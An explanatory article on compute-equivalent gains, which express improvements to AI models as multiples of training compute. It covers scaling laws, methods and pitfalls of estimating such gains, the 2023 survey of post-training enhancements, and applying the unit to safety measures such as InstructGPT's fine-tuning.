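# Compute-equivalent gains as a common unit for AI safety and AI capability

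## What a compute-equivalent gain measures, and why anyone would apply it to safety

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) expresses an improvement to an AI model as a multiple of its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A technique with a gain of 5 raises the model's score on a test as much as training it with five times the compute would. Researchers introduced the unit in 2023 to compare techniques that make models more capable after their initial training, such as giving a model a calculator or prompting it to reason step by step. Others have since applied it to AI safety, where it can express how much a safety measure reduces a model's capability and, with more difficulty, how much it improves safety.

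### Training, loss and scaling laws

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they feed it a huge amount of text, split into word fragments (tokens), and adjust its internal numbers (parameters) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. In post-training, they make the model useful, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. The term "post-training enhancement" also covers methods that don't change the parameters, such as a better prompt or scaffolding, which is a program that splits a task into steps and passes the model its own notes.

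Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), or C ≈ 6ND. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute excludes inference compute, the operations a trained model uses each time it produces an answer.

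Pretraining performance is usually measured by cross-entropy loss. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave the actual next token a one-in-four chance, the loss on that token is about 1.39. The cross-entropy loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better.

Loss falls with scale in a strikingly regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form of such a scaling law:

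L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here L∞ is a floor that loss cannot go below at any amount of compute, A is a constant, and α sets how fast loss falls as compute grows. In language models α is often small, so large multiples of compute yield modest reductions in loss. According to the same text, the slope differs between experimental set-ups and the law is a local empirical model, so numbers read off the curve far from where researchers measured it may be unreliable.

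Training is compute-optimal when it divides a fixed compute budget between model size and training text in the way that gives the best result. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute because it was trained on four times as much data. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often deliberately go far above this ratio, because a small model with a lot of training is cheap to run. Such a model uses more training compute than a compute-optimal model would need for the same score.

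### The definition

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Train a model compute-optimally with training compute C and measure its performance p on a test.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same training compute C and the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ at which a model without the enhancement would reach p*.
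4. The gain is C′/C.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step, which requires a baseline curve showing performance as a function of training compute for models without the enhancement.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that models without the enhancement score 40% after 10²² FLOP and 54% after 5 × 10²² FLOP. A new prompting method raises the smaller model's score from 40% to 54%. Then C is 10²², C′ is 5 × 10²², and the gain is 5. A rival method raises the smaller model's score only to 47%, half as many points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the rival's gain is the square root of 5, about 2.2, because each equal increase in score multiplies the compute needed by the same factor.

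A gain of 1 means that the technique didn't change the model's score, and a gain below 1 means that it lowered the score. For example, a change that lowers the score to what the baseline reached with half the compute has a gain of 0.5. Most safety measures that reduce a model's capability will have gains below 1.

When performance is loss and the power law holds, the definition turns into a formula. Write L* for the loss with the enhancement, and

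CEG = [(L(C) − L∞) / (L* − L∞)]^(1/α)

Suppose a technique removes a tenth of the loss above the floor. With α = 0.05, its gain is (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8. With α = 0.1, its gain is about 2.9. The technique is the same in both cases, but the curve is steeper in the second. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high gain can mean either that the enhancement is good or that more training compute does little for that particular test.

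Each compute-equivalent gain applies only to one test, one family of models and one reference scale (the amount of training compute at which it was measured). If giving a model a calculator yields a gain of 5 on an arithmetic test, the calculator is still not as useful overall as five times the training compute, because extra training tends to improve performance on nearly every task. The gain also excludes the compute that the enhancement itself uses, so the one-time compute for fine-tuning and any increase in inference compute are reported separately.

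### Where the idea came from

The idea behind compute-equivalent gains is older than the term. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, objected that researchers report progress in units that can't be compared. Even within one unit, gains of the same size can differ in importance. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. So Hernandez and Brown held the score fixed and measured the compute needed to reach it. They used the score of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match it fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months.

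That figure is sensitive to small differences in accuracy. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown note that the factor would have been 30 if training had stopped there. Near the top of a learning curve, a tiny difference in score corresponds to a lot of compute, and every later conversion of this kind has the same problem.

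Their measurement also runs in the opposite direction from the CEG. They measured how much less compute the new method needs to match the old method's score, while the four steps above measure how much more compute the old method needs to match the new method's score. Davidson and colleagues regard both definitions as valid, but the two give the same result only if the gain is the same at every scale.

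The same work contains an early version of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used, relative to a fixed reference method. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and methods became 25 times as efficient by the AlexNet measure, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. Hernandez and Brown call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the same product, and a report from Open Philanthropy on the speed of AI takeoff uses it to measure the distance to full automation. An enhancement with a CEG of 5 multiplies a model's effective compute by 5, at least on the test used to measure the gain.

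Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, came to the idea through a different problem: finding scaling laws for programs that learn by trial and error. The natural score for these programs often rises unevenly with skill. In the video game StarPilot, it takes some skill at aiming and dodging to reach a score of 5 or 10, but little more to reach 15 or 20. So they used compute as the score instead. A player's "intrinsic performance" is the minimum compute needed to train a model of any size in the family to the same average score, and a CEG is the ratio of two such amounts.

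This smoothness comes with a limitation. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that intrinsic performance, by definition, can't be used to determine how well an agent will perform with a given amount of compute. The CEG has the same limitation, because a gain of 5 is compatible with a model being either excellent or hopeless at the task.

Davidson and colleagues gave the measure its name and aimed to use it as a "common currency" across different tests. To compare 10% greater accuracy in mathematics with 10% greater accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test, they converted both into training compute. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain above 5. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) later estimated the same quantity for changes to the models' own algorithms.

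### Why carry it over to safety

Comparing progress in safety with progress in capability has the same problem with units. Suppose that over a year a developer's models go from 80% to 90% on a test of refusing dangerous requests, and from 40% to 60% on a test of mathematics. Capability gained twice as many percentage points, but safety had the larger proportional drop in errors, since failures on the refusal test halved while wrong answers in mathematics fell by only a third. Both comparisons are correct, so neither settles which is advancing faster. Training compute could serve as a shared unit. We could estimate how many times more compute last year's methods would have needed to reach each new score, then compare the two multiples.

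Funding and adoption depend on such comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued that techniques that greatly reduce a model's performance might not be adopted. They also made a compute-equivalent argument, a year before the term existed. Their method improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in model size did, so they argued that investing more in aligning existing models was, at that time, more cost-effective than training larger ones.

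The case for using training compute as a unit rests on its strong relationship with general capability, which may not extend to safety. Davidson and colleagues excluded fairness, alignment and safety benchmarks from their reported gains when they judged them less related to capabilities. Anyone who applies the unit to safety therefore has to show, for each test, that a usable baseline curve exists.

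### Three quantities that are easily confused

"The compute cost of safety" can mean several things:

- **Compute spent on safety:** the operations that the safety measure itself uses, as a fraction of the model's training compute.
- **Compute needed to undo the measure's cost:** the factor by which training compute must grow to win back the capability that the measure took away. This is the tax multiple. If the CEG doesn't vary with scale, it is the inverse of a CEG below 1.
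- **Compute that would buy the same safety:** the factor by which training compute would have to grow for a model without the measure to become equally safe. This is a CEG with a safety test in place of a capability test.

Everyday usage doesn't distinguish these quantities. The forum LessWrong defines the alignment tax as the extra developer time, extra compute and decreased performance that come with building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, so a single term covers the first two quantities.

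InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3, shows how far apart they can be. To make a model that follows instructions helpfully, honestly and harmlessly, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, had the contractors rank further answers, and then used reinforcement learning to train the model to give answers the contractors would prefer.

The fine-tuning took little compute compared with pretraining GPT-3, which had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations per second). Fine-tuning the largest model on the written answers took 4.9, and training the final version took 60, about 1.6% of the pretraining figure. Davidson and colleagues put the total nearer 0.3%, using a token count that omits the ordinary pretraining text the team mixed into the last stage.

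That mixing was meant to limit the damage. Models trained without it did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The model trained with it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, but still did worse on translation and on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. The tax multiple was therefore at most 1 on HellaSwag and above 1 on DROP. How far above 1 depends on GPT-3's baseline curve for DROP and can't be estimated from the 1.6%.

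The compute that would have bought the same result by scaling alone is of another order altogether. Human raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Since all the GPT-3 models saw 300 billion tokens, the larger one had used over 130 times as much pretraining compute, and it still lost. The gain on this measure is therefore above 130. Put as extra compute, that is about 130 further training runs against less than a fiftieth of one, a gap of nearly four orders of magnitude. (The 1.6% comes from the largest model and the 130 from the smallest, but a gap this wide survives the mismatch.)

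There are reasons to doubt the figure of 130. It is based on rater preference, which the reinforcement learning directly optimised, and Davidson and colleagues call the measure overly optimistic for that reason. The GPT-3 models also weren't compute-optimal. The largest was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter and the smallest on about 230, and these errors push the estimate in opposite directions.

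A preference for helpful answers is also only a loose measure of safety. Ouyang and colleagues found mixed results on tests that measure safety more directly. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but had no such advantage without that instruction. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tests was about 1, for the same 1.6% of compute.

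## Estimating the gain from a capability enhancement

Researchers usually have to estimate how much compute a larger model would need to match an enhanced one without the enhancement, because that larger model doesn't exist. They can set a lower bound on this compute with one suitable pair of models. If they have scores at two or more scales, they can draw a line through them and read the estimate from it, and if they have a fitted loss curve, they can calculate the estimate. A line or curve gives a more exact answer than a bound, but researchers must then assume how performance grows between and beyond the tested models.

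### Choosing what to compare

Davidson and colleagues used results from papers that introduced an enhancement, and ran no new experiments. On each test, they looked for a small enhanced model that outscored a larger plain model (one without the enhancement). Ideally, the two models share an architecture and a training method, and differ only in size, amount of training text and the enhancement.

Several of Davidson and colleagues' choices affect the estimated gain. When a paper offered more than one plain baseline, they used the best, which lowers the gain. When a paper fine-tuned on datasets of several sizes, they used the largest, because they were more interested in capable models. When several pairs on the same test qualified, they kept the pair with the highest gain, which raises the estimate. They also reported only the tests they considered most representative and rejected some tests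 graded by a language model.

Parameter counts are enough to compare the compute used to train the GPT-3 models, because they all trained on the same number of tokens. The versions of AlphaCode, a model that writes programs for coding contests, trained on different numbers. The 284-million-parameter version trained on 354 billion tokens and the 1.1-billion-parameter version on 590 billion, so the larger one has 3.9 times the parameters but used about 6.5 times the compute. With a set of techniques for better fine-tuning and for choosing which programs to submit, the smaller version solved 7.5% of the problems, while the larger version without them solved 6.7%. The gain from the techniques is therefore above 6, whereas comparing parameters alone would have given a lower bound of less than 4.

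### A lower bound from two models

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems, and a technique called verification for solving them. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on worked solutions, had it write 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems, and marked each solution as correct or incorrect based on its final answer. They then trained another model, the verifier, to predict those marks. Given a new problem, the first model writes 100 candidate solutions and the system submits the one the verifier rates highest.

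With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model that was only fine-tuned. Davidson and colleagues put the larger model's training compute at 26 times the smaller model's, so the gain is above 26. (175 divided by 6 is 29, but 26 fits a small model of 6.7 billion parameters, the size they give for that GPT-3 model elsewhere.) Cobbe and colleagues described the same result as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size.

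The result is only a lower bound because the 175-billion-parameter model still scored below the enhanced one. The matching plain model must be larger, but we can't tell from this pair how much larger. The bound also can't exceed the ratio between the largest and smallest models that the developer trained. The 26 is the ratio between two GPT-3 models. Several other bounds in the same survey, with values of 9 or 67, are ratios between models in Google's PaLM family, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. An enhancement with a bound of 67 therefore isn't necessarily better than one with a bound of 26, since the higher bound may only be due to a wider range of model sizes.

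An enhanced model that scores below a larger plain one also helps, because it sets an upper bound on the gain. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on web pages and scientific papers with the mathematical notation kept intact. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 52.4% and the plain 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 56.5%. The gain on that test is therefore below 9, the ratio of their compute. Davidson and colleagues allow the ratio itself as a rough estimate when the shortfall is small compared with the improvement from scaling.

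The bound for verification also depends on the set-up. With few training problems the verifier didn't help, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise correct answers before it learned to recognise correct reasoning. Generating more candidates per question raised the score up to about 400 candidates and lowered it after that, probably because a longer search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. The figure of 26 therefore applies to 7,500 training problems and 100 candidates per question.

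It also leaves out the compute used for verification. Training the verifier took little, since 100 solutions of about 200 tokens to each of 7,500 problems come to 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of GPT-3's pretraining. Using it takes much more, because every question requires 100 solutions and 100 ratings. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so one verified answer from the 6-billion-parameter model takes about seven times as much compute as one plain answer from the 175-billion-parameter model. At 200 tokens per solution, the extra inference compute would cancel the saving in training compute after roughly 700 million questions. The extra compute hardly matters for demonstrating a capability once, but it could matter a great deal to a company with a popular product.

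### Interpolating on a score curve

If plain models at two scales have taken the same test, it's possible to estimate the gain itself. The usual assumption is that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Suppose that multiplying compute by R raises the score by S points, and that an enhancement raises it by d points. Then

CEG = R^(d/S)

Davidson and colleagues applied this formula to a later improvement in verification. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a verifier for MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. Outcome supervision marks a whole solution by its final answer, so one that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning still counts as correct. Process supervision marks every step.

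The experiments used small and large models, and the large ones had about 200 times as much pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues read the results as showing that outcome supervision solved 52% of the problems at the small scale and 72% at the large one, so 200 times the compute added 20 percentage points. Process supervision added about 8 points, so its compute-equivalent gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

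Each extra point multiplies the estimated gain by 200^(1/20), or about 1.3. The estimate is even more sensitive to the slope of the line. If 200 times the compute had added 15 points, the gain would have been 17, and if it had added 25, just over 5. The 20-point figure is somewhat uncertain because Lightman and colleagues trained the small and large verifiers on different data, which may explain part of the difference.

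The large-scale results offer a rough check. The process-supervised verifier solved 78.2% of problems, about 6 points more than the outcome-supervised one, which corresponds to a gain of about 5 on the same line. This comparison is also imperfect. Lightman and colleagues warn that the outcome-supervision training set was ten times as large, while the process-supervision set favoured convincing wrong answers. Process supervision was probably worth several times the training compute on this test, but the evidence doesn't distinguish a gain of 5 from one of 8.

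The method also leaves out human labor. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training the process-supervised verifier used about 0.001% of the pretraining compute, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps. Even at five seconds per step, that would take more than a thousand hours.

Researchers who have plain models at three or more scales can check whether a straight line fits before they rely on it. Davidson and colleagues set three scales as the minimum for this method, although some of their own estimates use two. They advise caution even when the fit is good, since test scores can level off or fall as models grow.

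### Inverting a fitted loss curve

Cross-entropy loss changes more regularly with compute than most test scores do, so it allows a more formal version of the same calculation. Researchers first build a baseline curve from the best plain model at each amount of compute. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trains models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets and fits a curve to the lowest loss at each budget. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) keeps only the runs that reached a lower loss than every run with less compute, and leaves out one badly undertrained run. Including such runs in the baseline would overstate a new method's gain, because the plain model could have been trained better with the same compute.

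The simplest curve has no floor:

L = A · C^(−a)

The gain is then simply the ratio of the plain model's loss to the enhanced model's loss, raised to the power 1/a. Kaplan and colleagues estimated a at about 0.05 for language models trained compute-optimally. A tenfold increase in compute then lowers the loss by only 11%. Read the other way, small differences in loss are worth a lot of compute, because 1/a is 20:

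- A loss 1% higher corresponds to 1.01²⁰, or about 1.2 times less compute.
- A loss 10% higher corresponds to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 times less compute.

A change to a model that raises its loss by 10% therefore has a gain of 1/6.7, or about 0.15.

Researchers have observed this kind of leverage with Muon, a recent optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). *Muon* (2025) reports that with equal compute it reached a loss 2–4% lower than AdamW, the standard optimiser, and that it reached any given loss with 48–52% of the compute, a gain of about 2. This agrees with the formula, which for a = 0.05 gives a gain of 1.5 to 2.3 from a loss 2–4% lower.

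The estimated gain is sensitive to errors in the losses and in the exponent a. With a = 0.05, a 1% error in either loss changes the gain by about 22%. An error in the exponent matters more as the improvement gets larger. If the enhancement lowers the loss by 10%, the gain is about 8 at a = 0.05, 14 at a = 0.04, and less than 6 at a = 0.06.

The floor L∞, also called the irreducible loss, exists because earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next. Kaplan and colleagues' curve doesn't include it, although they noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* also sets it to zero, on the grounds that runs over a limited range of compute can't reveal where the floor is. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) regard the floor as crucial and found that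 leaving it out can understate the exponents by a factor of more than two.

For small changes near the measured models the floor hardly matters, but for large ones it matters enormously. Take a plain model with a loss of 2.6 and compare two curves that have the same slope at that point. One has no floor and an exponent of 0.05. The other has a floor of 1.7, and matching the slope requires an exponent of 0.144. These are the gains that each curve gives:

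| Change in loss | No floor | Floor of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 1% lower | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% lower | 8 | 11 |
| 20% lower | 87 | 390 |
| 30% lower | 1,250 | 1.1 million |

When loss is near its floor, the plain model would need almost unlimited compute to match a slightly lower loss. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) explains that a developer with enough compute reaches the same limit, where every way of dividing the compute between parameters and text works equally well and the fitted curve is no longer informative.

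An exponent is also valid only with the floor fitted alongside it. Combining the floor of 1.7 with the exponent of 0.05 would give a gain of about 900 for a 10% lower loss, whereas either curve gives about 10 with its own floor and exponent.

**How much to trust the fit.** A common form of the loss curve, from the work that produced Chinchilla, has a floor E, one term for the number of parameters and one for the number of tokens:

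L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Minimising this for each value of 6ND gives the lowest loss achievable with each compute budget. The hard part is estimating five numbers at once. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a computer starts from a grid of guesses (4,500 in the original version), improves each guess until the error stops falling, and keeps the best result.

Even the best-known fit of this kind contained mistakes. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the original plots and found that the search for the best fit had stopped too early. The original paper also rounded its estimates enough to substantially bias the curve's predictions. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, but the team had probably run fewer than 500.

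*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fits the five-number formula to AdamW and Muon, and the fits predict that Muon's advantage will have reversed by 7 billion parameters. At that size, with 20 tokens per parameter, the published numbers give a loss of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. The difference of about 0.002 is smaller than the typical errors of the fits, which are 0.003 and 0.005. The fits also give different values for the irreducible loss, 1.73 and 1.81, even though it should depend on the text and not on the optimiser. The prediction may be right, but these fits are weak evidence for it.

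### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues mostly used lower bounds and score lines, because the papers they drew on reported test scores. They sorted post-training enhancements into five types:

- **Tools**, such as a calculator or a web browser.
- **Prompting**, which changes the text that the model receives.
- **Scaffolding**, which organises the model's work and passes information between copies of it.
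- **Solution choice**, which generates several answers and selects one.
- **Data**, which improves the examples used for fine-tuning.

The table gives some of their results. One-time cost is the compute used for fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute. Inference cost is the compute used per answer, as a multiple of what the model used before the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Type | Gain | One-time cost | Inference cost |
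|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; about 1 on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | Prompting | Above 26 on one test; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought (reasoning step by step) | Prompting | Above 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| LATS (an agent that searches through possible actions) | Scaffolding | Above 10 on a programming test | None | 80 |
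| Verification | Solution choice | Above 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 |
| Process supervision, compared with outcome supervision | Solution choice | About 8 on MATH | 0.001% | 1 |
| Minerva's mathematical text | Data | About 5 on two easier tests; above 67 on two harder ones | 10% | 1 |
| Orca (fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations) | Data | About 10 | 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20. In a summary of the work, Davidson and colleagues gave a typical range of 5 to 30 on the relevant tests. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. Inference often took no more compute than before, but for some techniques it took a hundred times as much or more. Enhancements with higher gains tended to need more compute for either fine-tuning or inference.

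The survey also describes several agents but doesn't estimate a gain for them. A plain language model can't play Minecraft or run a chemistry experiment no matter how much it is trained, so no amount of training compute would match the improvement.

These 2023 results are for models that developers have since replaced, so they are now useful mainly as examples of the method. Davidson and colleagues didn't have high confidence in any single estimate, but thought that together the estimates showed the typical size of a gain. However, several of the errors push the estimates in the same direction, and averaging the estimates doesn't remove that bias the way it reduces random error.

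### How the estimates go wrong

**Badly trained baselines.** The largest PaLM has 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per parameter, far below the rule of thumb of 20. It therefore scored lower than a compute-optimal model with the same compute would have. On GSM8K, chain of thought improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter one did, and the survey recorded a gain of about 9. Part of that gain reflects how little the larger model got out of its compute. (The bias can also run the other way. If the small model is overtrained for its size and the large one is compute-optimal, the method understates the gain.)

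Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models of 52 and 175 billion parameters, which they expected to be less undertrained. On seven of the eight tests, the gain from chain of thought fell to between 1.2 and 2. The difference in training probably explains only part of the drop, because those seven tests also involve less mathematics and symbol manipulation, where chain of thought helps most. The survey's main table lists the gain from chain of thought as above 9, but in the second estimate it was below 5 on every test.

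On the eighth test, Aqua, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, yet the calculation gave a gain of 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute. This happened because, without chain of thought, the 175-billion-parameter model did worse than the 52-billion-parameter one. The fitted line therefore sloped downwards, and a better score corresponded to less compute. Davidson and colleagues call that estimate meaningless.

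**Models from different families.** Orca, which has 13 billion parameters, roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of tests. The two differ in architecture and training data as well as compute, and OpenAI hadn't published ChatGPT's training compute. Davidson and colleagues reasoned that it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and used the geometric midpoint, about 10, as their estimate of the gain. The uncertainty about ChatGPT's training alone would therefore allow a gain anywhere from 4 to 24. The estimate for Toolformer has a similar problem because it compares a model based on GPT-J with GPT-3. The estimate for LATS depends on the ratio of compute between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for which the survey again had only outside estimates.

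Researchers who introduce a technique have a reason to choose tests on which it does well, and to include a comparison with larger plain models mainly when it is flattering. The survey could estimate a gain only where there was such a comparison. Both kinds of selection would raise its estimates, and its rule of keeping the highest gain on each test raises them further.

The estimated gain from a technique can depend heavily on the test. One technique in the survey lets a model look up passages similar to the text it is predicting. Its gain was above 43 on a collection of Wikipedia articles and between 8 and 17 on a collection of general web text, but there was almost no improvement on two other tests. The Wikipedia result alone would make the technique seem far more useful than it is. Davidson and colleagues recommend controlled experiments that compare compute-optimal models from one family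 on tests chosen in advance.

The survey's largest estimated gain is 1,200,000, for Minerva. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 25.4% on MATH with majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer. Plain PaLM scored 1.5%, 4.4% and 8.8% at its three sizes. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain by fitting a line to the plain PaLM scores and extrapolating it to 25.4%.

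That multiple corresponds to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 19,000 times the compute of the largest PaLM, but the three models that determine the line span a factor of only 67 in compute. The scores also curve upwards, since the step from 62 to 540 billion parameters added more points than the step from 8 to 62 billion. A line through only the two larger models would reduce the gain to about 210,000. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high and suggest that scores don't grow in a straight line. The lower bound of 67 is much more solid because the smallest Minerva, even without voting, scored 14.1% and beat the largest PaLM.

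The survey's figure for Minerva's extra training, about 10% of pretraining, also needs correcting. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version, which produced the very large gain, on a further 164 billion tokens, or about 21% of the 780 billion used in pretraining.

Other extrapolations go wrong in the same way. To estimate the gain from LATS on a question-answering test, Davidson and colleagues used two plain models, one of which had ten times the compute of the other and scored 15 points higher. LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent, so the formula gave a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call this estimate very uncertain.

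In a similar projection, which they called naive, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K with fine-tuning alone. *TinyGSM* (2023) later reported passing 80% with small models fine-tuned on problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5 and combined with a verifier. The projection assumed the original training set, so this result doesn't refute it. But using the projection as a baseline curve would mean crediting a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a gain of more than seven million.

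Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain was above 20 on three kinds of test and above 7 on question answering. It showed no significant improvement on translation, although one of its tools was a translation system. A table that lists Toolformer at "above 20" next to a general technique such as majority voting therefore compares a gain on a few skills with a gain on many. An average over a fixed set of tests would be fairer, but somebody would have to decide which tests to include and how much weight to give each.

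Suppose one technique has a gain of 5 and another a gain of 10. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, their combined gain is 50 only when using both adds as many points as the sum of what each adds alone. They may add fewer points together because they fix the same mistakes or because the score is approaching 100%. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is well below the product, but they had too little data to test this.

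In the one case where the separate and combined scores are available, the combined gain doesn't fall short of the product of the separate gains. On GSM8K, the largest PaLM scored 56.5%. Majority voting alone raised this to 74.4%, Minerva's extra training alone raised it to 58.8%, and the two together raised it to 78.5%. Measured on a line through the plain PaLM scores, the gain is about 4 for voting, about 1.2 for the extra training, and nearly 6 for both together, slightly more than the product. This is a single test, and all three gains depend on extending the line beyond the largest plain model.

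AlphaCode's results give less support for multiplying the gains from separate enhancements. Its developers added six techniques one after another to the 1.1-billion-parameter version, sampling 1,000 candidate programs per problem, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. But three of the six steps lowered the score, including the last one. Because the developers added the techniques in only one order, the results can't show how much each would have helped alone.

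## Estimates since 2023, and how the number changes with scale

The enhancements in the 2023 survey needed little compute compared with pretraining, and the survey gave most of them a single number. Neither simplification works well any more, because post-training for reasoning models now takes substantial compute, and experiments on model architecture have found gains that grow as training runs get larger.

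### Reasoning training

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI fine-tuned it on worked chains of thought, then used reinforcement learning to improve them, so it works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1.

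Epoch AI collected scores and compute estimates for OpenAI's GPT models and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that maps pretraining compute to score. The curve levels off at the bottom and top of the scale, unlike the straight line in the 2023 survey. The gain is the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, divided by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9 for o1 at its highest reasoning setting. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

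Part of that gain comes from inference compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", so Epoch AI could compare the two modes. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which for a total gain of 10 means a factor of about 3 each. Extended thinking also made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and the gain tended to grow with the token allowance. A figure of 10 for reasoning training therefore depends on how much thinking the model is allowed.

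The baseline curve probably makes the estimate too low. Later GPT models had more compute and better pretraining methods than earlier ones, but the curve attributes all of the improvement to compute. This overstates the benefit of extra compute, so GPT-4o appears to need less of it to match o1 than it actually would.

The choice of tests, by contrast, inflates the estimated gain, because benchmarks tend to have answers that a computer can verify, and reasoning models do best on such questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as high on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. The model pairs are also partly guesswork. Epoch AI treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

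### One capability scale from many tests

If the gain depends so much on the test, one remedy is to combine many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. Write θ for a model's capability, d for a benchmark's difficulty and s for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Then

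score = σ(s · (θ − d))

where σ is a sigmoid running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because benchmarks share models, the fit can compare two models that never took the same test.

The fit uses no information about compute. To bring compute in, Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises with the natural logarithm of training compute C:

θ = k · ln C + b

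Better methods raise b, and k is the return on compute. A difference of Δθ in capability is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(Δθ/k).

The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding those trained on the outputs of larger models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The training compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

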